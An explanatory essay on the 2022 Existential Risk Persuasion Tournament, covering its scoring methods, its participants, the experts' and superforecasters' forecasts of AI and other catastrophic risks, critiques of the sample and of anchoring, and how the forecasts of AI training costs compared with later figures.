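# Scoring the short-run questions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

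## Why forecasts of extinction were paired with questions that resolve sooner

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions and how to judge them, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated the chance of global disaster from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes, and answered many smaller questions about things like AI test scores and energy prices. Some were domain experts, with specialist knowledge of the risk a question concerned. The rest were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments.

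The tournament's questions define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the end of humanity or its reduction to fewer than 5,000 people. The median domain expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The median superforecaster put the chances at 9% and 1%.

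Waiting until 2100 will not settle that disagreement. The answer would come too late for anyone deciding now how much to spend on prevention, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival would provide almost no evidence about which forecast was better. Someone who gave extinction a 1% chance gave survival a 99% chance, and someone who gave extinction 6% gave survival 94%, so survival would favor the first forecast over the second by a factor of only about 1.05.

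The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also asked the people who forecast extinction questions that would resolve much sooner. A question resolves when its answer is settled under criteria written in advance. Some were due to resolve by the end of 2024, some in 2030, and the rest in 2050, 2100 or later. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers when FRI published its first scores in 2025, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. FRI hoped these answers would help show whose long-run forecasts to believe.

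### What a superforecaster's record covers

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers and Don Moore. Starting in 2011, the project competed in and won a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, with roughly 100 to 150 questions a year about world events. The project recruited several thousand volunteers, scored their forecasts, and called the most accurate of them superforecasters.

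That record is real but narrow. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that most of the project's forecasts looked only one to six months ahead. It also reports that about 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at landing on the right side of 50%. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance at that point, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Their accuracy did not collapse within the first year, but it could still decline slowly over the decades to 2100.

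Forecasting skill might also not carry over to this subject matter. Elections, wars and growth rates have long histories, so a good forecaster can start from how often such things happened before, but there is no such history for a machine that can do most human work. A superforecaster's habits of starting from base rates and revising in small steps might still help there, or they might produce a steady bias toward expecting little change. The record up to 2022 was not enough to determine which.

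### The March 2022 proposal

Three months before the tournament opened, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that an ordinary forecasting tournament would be inadequate because of a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve soon can be scored cleanly but have a debatable link to extinction, while questions about extinction are plainly relevant but can't be scored for decades. Ordinary tournaments handle short-run questions well but reward nothing else, such as finding an event that would serve as an early warning or writing an explanation that helps someone else forecast better.

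They also expected delay to change how people forecast. In Tetlock's earlier work on political experts, accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", people who reason from one big theory, when they made five-year forecasts within their own specialty. Tetlock thought that distant feedback frees people to follow their theories rather than the data. If so, a question about 2100 encourages the people who know most about the subject to do the same.

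The first of their two substitutes was a set of early indicators: events that resolve within a few years, each with its own link to the long-run risk and little overlap with the others. Choosing them well is hard, so Karger and colleagues proposed a way to grade a candidate before anyone knows its answer. Ask a panel for the probability of the distant event if the indicator happens, and again if it does not. Then compute

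Evidence Ratio = |mean forecast if yes − mean forecast if no| ÷ (average spread of the panel's forecasts + ε)

where the spread is the standard deviation within each branch and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A good indicator moves the panel a lot and leaves its members closer together. In their illustration, the early event is an AI system scoring above 70% on APPS, a programming test, by 2030. If that happens, the probability of global economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45%; if it does not, 10%. With an invented spread of 10 percentage points in each branch, the ratio is about 3.5. Their contrasting example is the Boston Red Sox winning the 2030 World Series. The growth forecast is 15% either way, so the ratio is zero.

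This grades an indicator by how much forecasters think an event matters. That is the best anyone can do in advance, but the forecasters may be wrong.

The second substitute was reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict other people's predictions. One team of accurate forecasters guesses the median answer of another such team, so the result is available within days even when the question is about 2100. Karger and colleagues called such measures a silver standard and real outcomes the gold standard. They conceded that two teams can agree because they share a misconception.

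They were not confident about long horizons themselves. As a rough guess they modeled accuracy as

accuracy after t years = short-run accuracy × d^√t

with d = 0.75 for forecasters who wait for real outcomes and d = 0.9 for those who get quick feedback through reciprocal scoring. Put in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and the first group keeps about 8% of its short-run accuracy and the second about 39%. Neither value of d came from data. Still, it is telling that the people who designed this kind of tournament advised policymakers to be wary of very long-run forecasts, and to lean on a succession of forecasts five to ten years out. They also wagered that superforecasters would come out ahead.

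### The inference, step by step

The case for pairing short questions with long ones comes down to this:

1. Accuracy on questions that resolve soon reveals skill, and not merely luck.
2. That skill carries over to longer horizons.
3. The long-run estimates of the accurate forecasters therefore deserve more weight than everyone else's.

Any of these steps can fail on its own. If there are few questions, or their answers are correlated, luck can decide the ranking. Skill at two-year forecasts might consist of knowing that little changes in two years, which doesn't help with eighty-year forecasts. And knowing which forecasters are more accurate matters only if their long-run estimates differ from those of the less accurate forecasters.

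The 2023 announcement of the results included a plan to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The 2024 answers bear on the first step because they show whether some forecasters beat others by more than chance. They also show whether the better forecasters lean toward high or low estimates of risk. The second step can first be tested in 2030, when FRI can check whether the people who did well at two years also did well at eight. The 2050 questions extend that check to 28 years. The third step can't be tested directly before 2100. In 2050, the most anyone will have is a trend in how well skill persists and a judgment about whether to extend it another fifty years.

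The tournament itself gives some reason to doubt the second step. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They interpret this as a sign that people look for confirming evidence when there is less risk of an embarrassing score. If so, the same person forecasts differently at short and long range, and a good score at one range is little evidence of accuracy at the other. But the pattern also fits a simpler explanation, that the worried participants expect a few ordinary years followed by a few dangerous decades. Only questions that resolve later can distinguish between these explanations.

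### How to score a probability

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. (Some authors, Karger and colleagues among them, add the errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every number.)

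The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster reports p and the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

Rare events are awkward to score. The table gives the Brier score and, for comparison, the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

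| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Log score, does not happen | Log score, happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 | 0.030 | 3.51 |
| 6% | 0.0036 | 0.8836 | 0.062 | 2.81 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When an event does not happen, the scores for forecasts of 1% and 3% differ by only 0.0008, even though one forecaster sees three times the risk. Moving from 60% to 70% on an event that does happen improves the score by 0.07, almost ninety times as much. Questions about rare events therefore have little effect on an average over many questions.

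When an event is rare, the better forecaster usually gets the worse score. If the true chance is 3%, the event fails to happen 97% of the time, and each time a forecaster who said 1% scores slightly better than one who said 3%. The forecaster who said 3% does better only on average, because of a large gain on the rare occasions when the event occurs. For that average advantage to reach two standard errors takes roughly 1,200 independent questions, each with a 3% chance, and there are not that many independent questions about extinction.

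Karger and colleagues recommended the logarithmic score for these risks because it penalizes complacency more heavily. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong takes an infinite penalty. This helps with incentives, but as the table shows, the score barely separates a 1% forecast from a 3% forecast as long as the event hasn't happened.

Numerical questions need a different score. Asked what an AI system will score on a test, a forecaster can give quantiles: a median, which the answer is equally likely to fall above or below, or a 90th percentile, which the forecaster thinks the answer has a 90% chance of falling below. The quantile loss, also called pinball loss, grades each of these separately. For a quantile at level τ with stated value v and true answer y:

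- if y is at or above v, the loss is τ × (y − v);
- if y is below v, the loss is (1 − τ) × (v − y).

Suppose a forecaster's 90th percentile for a test result is 60 points. If the result is 70, the loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it is 50, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Both misses are ten points, but the first loss is nine times as large because a result above the 90th percentile was supposed to be unusual. Raising the stated value reduces the loss for results above it and increases the loss for results below it. The two effects balance exactly at the value the result has a 90% chance of falling below. For the median, both weights are 0.5, so the loss is half the distance between the forecast and the answer. Unlike the Brier score, this loss is in the units of the question, so scores for prices and percentages need rescaling before they are averaged.

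### What was known about forecasts over decades

In 2022, there was very little evidence about how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy had looked for past forecasts ten or more years ahead whose accuracy it could check, but mostly found reasons why it could not. Many were too vague. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying what counted as reliable. Others were precise enough (one from 1980 put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000), but almost none came with a probability. There was also rarely a simple rule to compare them with, so a forecast might have been accurate only because the question was easy.

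The best evidence on how accuracy changes with the length of a forecast came from Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts. People often cite it for the claim that expert accuracy falls toward chance about five years out. Open Philanthropy checked the numbers and found a smaller decline than that claim suggests. The study also had hardly any results beyond five years.

Some forecasts for 25 years ahead had been made in 1988 and 1997, but they were still unscored at the time of the tournament in 2022, the year the last of them came due. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) later reported the results. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group had also judged which borders would change. The paper compared specialists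 with well-educated generalists, who were not superforecasters because the label did not exist when they made their forecasts.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
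| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predict no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists remained more accurate than the generalists over 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened in that period and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialist knowledge did not improve forecasts at any horizon. These results moderately support the second step of the inference in one of the two subjects.

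I would not rely heavily on the study by Tetlock and colleagues. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the evidence that specialists could predict change over 25 years comes from 34 forecasts about those three. Forecasters answered in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a reasonable chance of success.

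A question asked in 1997 about the use of nuclear weapons in combat comes closest to the XPT's problem. The proliferation specialists gave it a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. No such attack came, so the specialists scored better, and by the three-step inference their longer forecasts deserved more weight. But at 100 years the specialists said 40% and the generalists 42%, so giving the specialists more weight barely changed the estimate for 2097.

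The ranking was not secure either. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the same forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.85, worse than the generalists' 0.73.

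## How the 2022 tournament worked and what its two groups predicted

The XPT again compared specialists with generalists, but this time the two groups argued with each other for four months. FRI recruited superforecasters through personal messages and their shared online forum. To find experts, it wrote to university departments, AI companies and think tanks, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, FRI's research director said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Two analysts judged their expertise from publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements.

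The analysts chose 80 experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate, and 15 who study long-run risks in general. They chose the most experts on AI because it was the subject of the most questions.

Published accounts disagree about how many superforecasters and experts took part. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in both its full report and *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forum posts that FRI co-wrote in 2023, including Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reverse the figures. The dropout rates show that the first count is right. According to a footnote in the tournament's 2025 paper, 72 superforecasters and 39 experts finished. *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written comparison of two versions of that paper, reproduces the footnote. If 89 superforecasters and 80 experts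 started, 19% and 51% dropped out, which matches the rates people cite from the full report. With the figures reversed, the rates would be 10% and 56%.

### The four stages

1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. FRI formed teams of superforecasters and separate teams of experts, with the experts' fields mixed together. Team members compared forecasts and revised them.
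3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts now argued with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the forecasts of other teams and made its last changes.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, and Karger thinks they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and FRI paid the winners cash prizes. Each team also wrote a summary of its main arguments.

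The tournament covered 59 topics. FRI asked about most of them for several dates and counted each date as a separate question, making 172 questions in total. For example, whether AI would cause human extinction counted as three questions because FRI asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100. Errors on the same topic tend to be correlated across dates, so someone who underestimates AI progress up to 2024 will probably underestimate it up to 2030 too.

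Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe and extinction. Another 45 topics were smaller indicators, such as the cost of the largest AI training run. FRI gave each participant a random selection of these and invited them to answer more, so each one received relatively few answers. Karger said a flaw of the project was that FRI had too few early forecasts on the smaller questions to measure whether the groups moved closer together on them.

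### Paying people for forecasts about 2100

For questions due by 2030, FRI set aside grant money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. For the long-run risks, it used reciprocal scoring, a method Karger and colleagues had proposed. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would each say, and FRI rewarded only those two predictions.

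This example shows how that works for AI extinction by 2100. The final median forecasts were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. Anna and Ben are invented, and the score is the squared error in percentage points, which is the simplest rule for an illustration.

| | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own belief | 0.1% | 10% |
| Prediction of superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 2% |
| Prediction of experts' median | 4% | 5% |
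| Error on superforecasters | (0.5 − 0.38)² = 0.01 | (2 − 0.38)² = 2.62 |
| Error on experts | (4 − 3)² = 1.00 | (5 − 3)² = 4.00 |
| Total (lower is better) | 1.01 | 6.62 |

Anna wins. She would still win if her own belief were 10% and Ben's 0.1%, because their own beliefs don't enter the score.

Squared error also works poorly for small probabilities. Someone who predicts 0.01% when the superforecasters' figure is 0.38% is too low by a factor of 38, but the squared error is only 0.14 (in squared percentage points). Missing the experts' 3% by one percentage point gives a squared error of 1, about seven times as large.

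The method encourages participants to look for the true answer only if they expect the other group to be accurate, because then their best guess at the group's answer is also their best guess at the truth. Karger's counterexample was predicting what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated subject, where the safest answer may be 50% whatever the facts. A participant who thought superforecasters were badly wrong about AI would earn the most by predicting the answer they would give, not the one the participant believed.

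Karger described an experiment that gives reciprocal scoring some support. FRI researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and gave them questions that would soon have answers. One group had no incentive for accuracy, one earned money for accurately predicting real events, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but the experiment used questions on which superforecasters already had a record of being right, and they have no such record for 2100.

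Hadshar describes the tournament's long-run forecasts as incentivized through reciprocal scoring. According to Karger's more precise account, FRI's report mainly presents participants' own stated beliefs, for which FRI did not pay them. The estimates of 6%, 3% and 0.38% were therefore unpaid, although FRI did pay participants for a related task.

### Who was good at predicting the others

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. Superforecasters predicted participants' views better than experts did overall, but their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters.

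If reciprocal scoring identifies good judgment, these results count in favor of low estimates. Earlier research had found that people who do well on it also tend to forecast near events well, though nobody had shown this for distant events. However, people often assume that others think roughly as they do, and when a group's median is low, that assumption alone can lead members with low estimates to predict it accurately.

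A finding in the 2025 paper by Karger and colleagues fits this explanation. Participants with strong concerns about AI expected other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk to be higher than they were. These participants could still have been right about AI, even though they misjudged how many others agreed with them.

### The forecasts for 2100

These are the two groups' final medians. For a particular risk, the experts are the specialists in that field.

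| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from causes other than humans | 0.004% | about 0.004% | 1 |

In percentage points, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, according to FRI's announcement. As a ratio, they disagreed nearly as much about nuclear extinction as about AI. Ratios matter more for a cost-benefit calculation, because an eightfold difference in probability makes an eightfold difference in expected deaths, while percentage points matter more to someone trying to keep a risk below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

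The last row of the table shows that experts were no higher than the other group on asteroids and other natural causes. This rules out the explanation that experts simply gave higher numbers for everything or handled small probabilities badly, since either should have raised their estimates here too. The groups agreed about asteroids, which have a long record from which to estimate a frequency, but disagreed about dangers with no such record.

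Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 2.13% for AI and 1.8% for biological causes. But when FRI asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster could think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and still want more people working to prevent it.

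For 2030, superforecasters put AI extinction at 0.0001%, or one in a million, and AI catastrophe at 0.01%.

### When they expected advanced AI

FRI asked when a single AI system would meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a human;
- answer questions well across many fields of expertise;
- solve interview-level problems from the APPS programming test;
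- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play.

Hadshar gives the answers, together with the number of people behind them:

| Group | People | Median year | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 32 to 34 | 2060 | 2035 to 2120 |
| All experts | 23 to 24 | 2046 | 2029 to 2097 |
| AI experts | 9 | 2046 | 2029 to 2100 |

The medians are 14 years apart, a small gap compared with the ranges, which span about 70 years or more. The experts predicted that an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters predicted 2050. Karger concluded that both groups expected impressive progress and disagreed much more about what it would lead to than about the progress itself.

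Nine people is a small sample for judging what AI experts think, and some questions had fewer. For example, only five AI experts forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists.

Economic growth shows how much this can matter. Karger named it as one of the strongest disagreements outside the risk questions. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In Hadshar's figures, the 25% is the median of five people's forecasts. When FRI asked the same question in a survey after the tournament, the median was 5% among 23 AI experts and 3% among 78 superforecasters, which reduced the gap from about ninefold to less than twofold. The survey was unpaid and involved no discussion, so it isn't clearly the better measure, but the original 25% looks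 unreliable.

Some of the superforecasters' answers in the same survey were inconsistent. They gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. About 38% of them agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least even odds by 2070. Their median probability of AGI by 2070 was 13%, with AGI defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or bring about an equally profound change. That is hard to reconcile with their median date of 2060 for "advanced AI" unless they thought a system could meet all four of FRI's conditions and still fall well short of replacing workers.

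### The arguments for slow progress

Much of the argument was about scaling laws, the regular patterns by which AI systems improve as developers use more computing power and data. Teams that expected slow progress thought these patterns might stop holding, and that further advances would then require new discoveries. Some participants thought regulation or limits on data would slow scaling before that happened. One argument was that we might live in a simulation in which nobody can build AGI.

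Many superforecasters also distrusted the excitement about AI. A superforecaster who expected faster progress recalled that colleagues saw the recent advances as more of the hype that had led to disappointment before. He understood their skepticism, because human-level AI had seemed about 30 years away for 75 years to anyone who followed the subject through headlines. He changed the mind of one colleague who doubted that an AI system could understand cause and effect. Reading the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causal reasoning, made the problem look solvable.

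Teams expecting faster progress pointed to recent language models, the possibility that war would start an AI arms race, and AI's record of progressing faster than forecasters predicted. Forecasters who disagreed usually replied that these teams gave too much weight to the last few years and too little to the longer history of AI. A forecaster who relies on that longer history will be right in most years but badly wrong when progress speeds up.

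Besides expecting slower progress, the less worried participants were more optimistic that developers could align AI systems with human values, and more confident that people would decline to use dangerous ones. They also argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. That argument is compatible with fast AI progress, but timing did matter to superforecasters, who more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI on the assumption that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070.

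### How little they persuaded each other

The clearest movement was on human extinction caused by AI by 2100. AI experts' forecast fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% by the end, and superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger noted that the change was statistically significant if the forecasts are treated as independent, but advised against relying on that because participants had been talking to each other and following the same news. He thought persuasion was "largely a wash".

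Discussion affected the two groups differently. Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' predicted dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts widened by 35%. There were only nine AI experts, so one or two people could have caused the widening.

In some exchanges, participants never discussed the risks themselves. Karger described experts who based their forecasts on *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal estimates of existential risks. Superforecasters answered that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and both sides kept repeating their arguments. Other exchanges were more productive, usually when someone pointed out a fact that another person had overlooked.

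Participants blamed the format as well. Many had lost interest after months of work by the time FRI merged the teams. One said that strong team identities made people stubborn. Another wanted video calls, and doubted that people could discuss such complicated subjects properly in comment threads. A third recalled spending about 90 minutes on one early pandemic forecast, then often waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning was forgotten.

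Karger and colleagues accepted part of this in their 2025 paper. According to the passages in *Deep Analysis*, they wrote that it may have been a mistake not to keep participants anonymous throughout, as the Delphi method does. Delphi panelists revise their estimates over several rounds without knowing who said what, so nobody has to back down in public. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that he would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates more.

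### Complaints about the sample

The experts had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good and many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People rarely choose such work if they think the risk is negligible, so critics suspected that a broader group of AI researchers would have given lower estimates of the risk.

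Karger agreed that this was a convenience sample, made up of people willing to spend four months forecasting, and said that FRI does not claim it represents experts in general. He would have preferred to start from a defined population, as Katja Grace's surveys of published computer scientists do. He also said the sample could be biased in the other direction, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the risks weren't real, which suggests that the superforecasters who joined were more worried than average.

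He was reassured that the experts' estimates resembled those in earlier studies, but the resemblance is reassuring only if those studies had better samples. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, only 17% of those contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

The high dropout rate among experts adds to the uncertainty. One reader of FRI's announcement suggested that joining a months-long forecasting tournament is an odd choice for an expert, so those who stay may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including extinction from AI. Karger considered the dropouts a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, but not for the final medians, because the people who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and he guessed that those who left wouldn't have changed theirs much either.

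### Complaints about effort

Several participants were unimpressed by their teammates. One recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 people would ever live in the future. Another had a teammate who said that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. Only about a third of that team's members joined the discussion.

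The participant who described that group also believed that FRI had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster. If so, the label meant less than FRI said it did, but the participant gave no evidence of how FRI had classified them. Another participant, who had found the tournament through a blog, said they had no relevant qualifications. FRI used blogs to recruit experts, so it may have admitted this person as one. A third had the impression that FRI had not been strict in selecting superforecasters.

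Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, said that some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He saw good and bad work in both groups. His main defense was that critics can say of any study that its participants should have tried harder, and that earlier studies of these risks had gotten less effort from experts and superforecasters.

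Using medians limits the effect of careless answers. A handful of absurd answers barely shifts the median of a group of 80, however extreme they are, but a single careless answer can shift the median of a group of five or nine a lot. This complaint is therefore most serious for the AI experts' forecasts on questions that few of them answered.

### Did the numbers come from the question materials?

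FRI's background material for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, a range from 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. The AI experts' first median estimate for extinction was 6%. A critic suggested that the experts had anchored on the list, meaning that they started from its numbers and adjusted too little.

Anchoring may be part of the explanation, but superforecasters had access to the same material and gave 0.5%. It can explain the gap only if superforecasters resist it much better, which the critic believed but nobody tested. Anchoring could also have lowered the worried participants' estimates. One who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22% thought that others had treated published estimates of around 10% as the extreme view and didn't want to go higher.

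FRI's own survey of the public gives more cause for concern. Several hundred people recruited online gave median estimates of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, close to what the tournament's participants said. FRI then showed them eight or ten known probabilities, including those of rare events such as death by lightning, and asked for answers as odds instead of percentages. The median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million, and the median for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

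The lower figures aren't necessarily better. When FRI removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They seem to have meant "very unlikely" and picked whichever number seemed to fit.

An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both points are reasonable, but even an effect thousands of times smaller would exceed the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%. As of September 2024, FRI had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

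The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published two reviews of FRI's report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. They raised questions about anchoring on earlier forecasts, the choice of experts, participants' lack of training and possible bias from dropouts. FRI's researchers had not replied in writing when The Unjournal summarized the reviews. The Unjournal later had the language model Claude write *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the 2023 report with the 2025 paper. The 2025 paper adds a discussion of Delphi methods but, according to *Deep Analysis*, has no formal analysis of dropout bias.

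The reviewers also objected that FRI's confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty. FRI calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling its participants, so they show how much a median would vary with a different sample of similar people. They can be narrow even if the whole group is wrong.

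## The first checks in 2023: training costs and language benchmarks

FRI stopped accepting forecasts on October 31, 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and GPT-4, a much stronger language model, in March 2023. The earliest AI questions were not due until the end of 2024, but people were already comparing the forecasts with the news by the summer of 2023.

### The cost of the largest training run

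One question asked how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. In practice, this meant a single training run, in which a developer feeds data through a model and adjusts it until it performs well. For 2024, the median superforecaster answered $35 million, with a 95th percentile of $70 million. The experts' median was about $65 million in most accounts and $60 million in Hadshar's.

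Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost about $60 million to train. OpenAI trained it in 2022, probably before the tournament closed. If so, the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was already too low when they submitted it. The experts' median implied almost no growth over the next two years.

The forecasters had an excuse, because it was unclear in October 2022 how much OpenAI was spending on GPT-4, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with FRI. But at least one participant knew more about the model than the public did, having seen its score on one of the tournament's language tests months before the release. This participant declined to answer the question about that test.

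The superforecasters' error for 2024 came more from their starting point than from their growth rate. Some teams estimated that recent large training runs cost about $10 million. Reaching $35 million from there in 26 months requires growth of about 78% a year, within the range of 34% to 91% that Epoch AI derived from past spending. Starting from $60 million, the same growth would have produced a forecast of $210 million.

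The median forecasts for the cost of the largest training run in 2030 were about $100 million for superforecasters and $180 million for experts, which implies growth of less than 20% a year after 2024. A bad starting point can't explain forecasts of such slow growth. In 2023, the journalist Kelsey Piper and a co-author called these forecasts massive underestimates and expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

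### Why the teams expected low costs

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, collected the teams' written arguments. Forecasters with low figures started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Those with high figures started from what large companies could afford, or from government projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and assumed that spending would climb quickly toward that level. The main arguments for low costs were:

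- Costs looked flat. GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million in 2020, and one team thought Google's 2022 language model PaLM cost about as much as AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017.
- The earlier growth could not continue. One team calculated that it would lead to $200 billion runs by 2023 or 2024, more than any company's whole budget.
- Meta and Google were cutting costs, and some forecasters suspected that researchers had built expensive models to show off.
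- Text was running out. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model suggested that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on, so one team expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla.
- Cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset any growth in the models.

Some of these arguments are weak even without hindsight. Showing that $200 billion is impossible does not rule out $200 million. The Chinchilla result concerned how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text, and a smaller model trained on more text can cost just as much. Cheaper chips reduce the price of a given model, but a company competing with rivals may spend the savings on a better one. Teams with higher forecasts did point to competition between rich companies.

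The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them during the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The arguments above are the most likely reason, but nobody measured which ones changed anyone's mind. There were few early forecasts, so some of the change may also come from differences in who answered at each stage. Only 14 to 21 experts answered the questions about computing, and five or six of them were AI specialists. If the discussion caused the change, it made the experts less accurate.

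### How the question came out

The Forecasting Research Institute's criteria for the training-cost question included unreleased models and allowed a panel of experts to settle the answer if no authoritative source existed. The institute's 2025 summary did not give an answer. The best available figure comes from a similar question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, which covers several years and resolved at $178 million for its first date.

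If that is the figure for the end of 2024, the largest run cost five times the superforecasters' median forecast and 2.7 times the experts'. It cost 2.5 times the superforecasters' 95th percentile and almost exactly what the experts had predicted for 2030. The Metaculus forecasts were closer, with a median of $128 million and the middle half between $60 million and $214 million.

### What the forecasts implied about transformative AI

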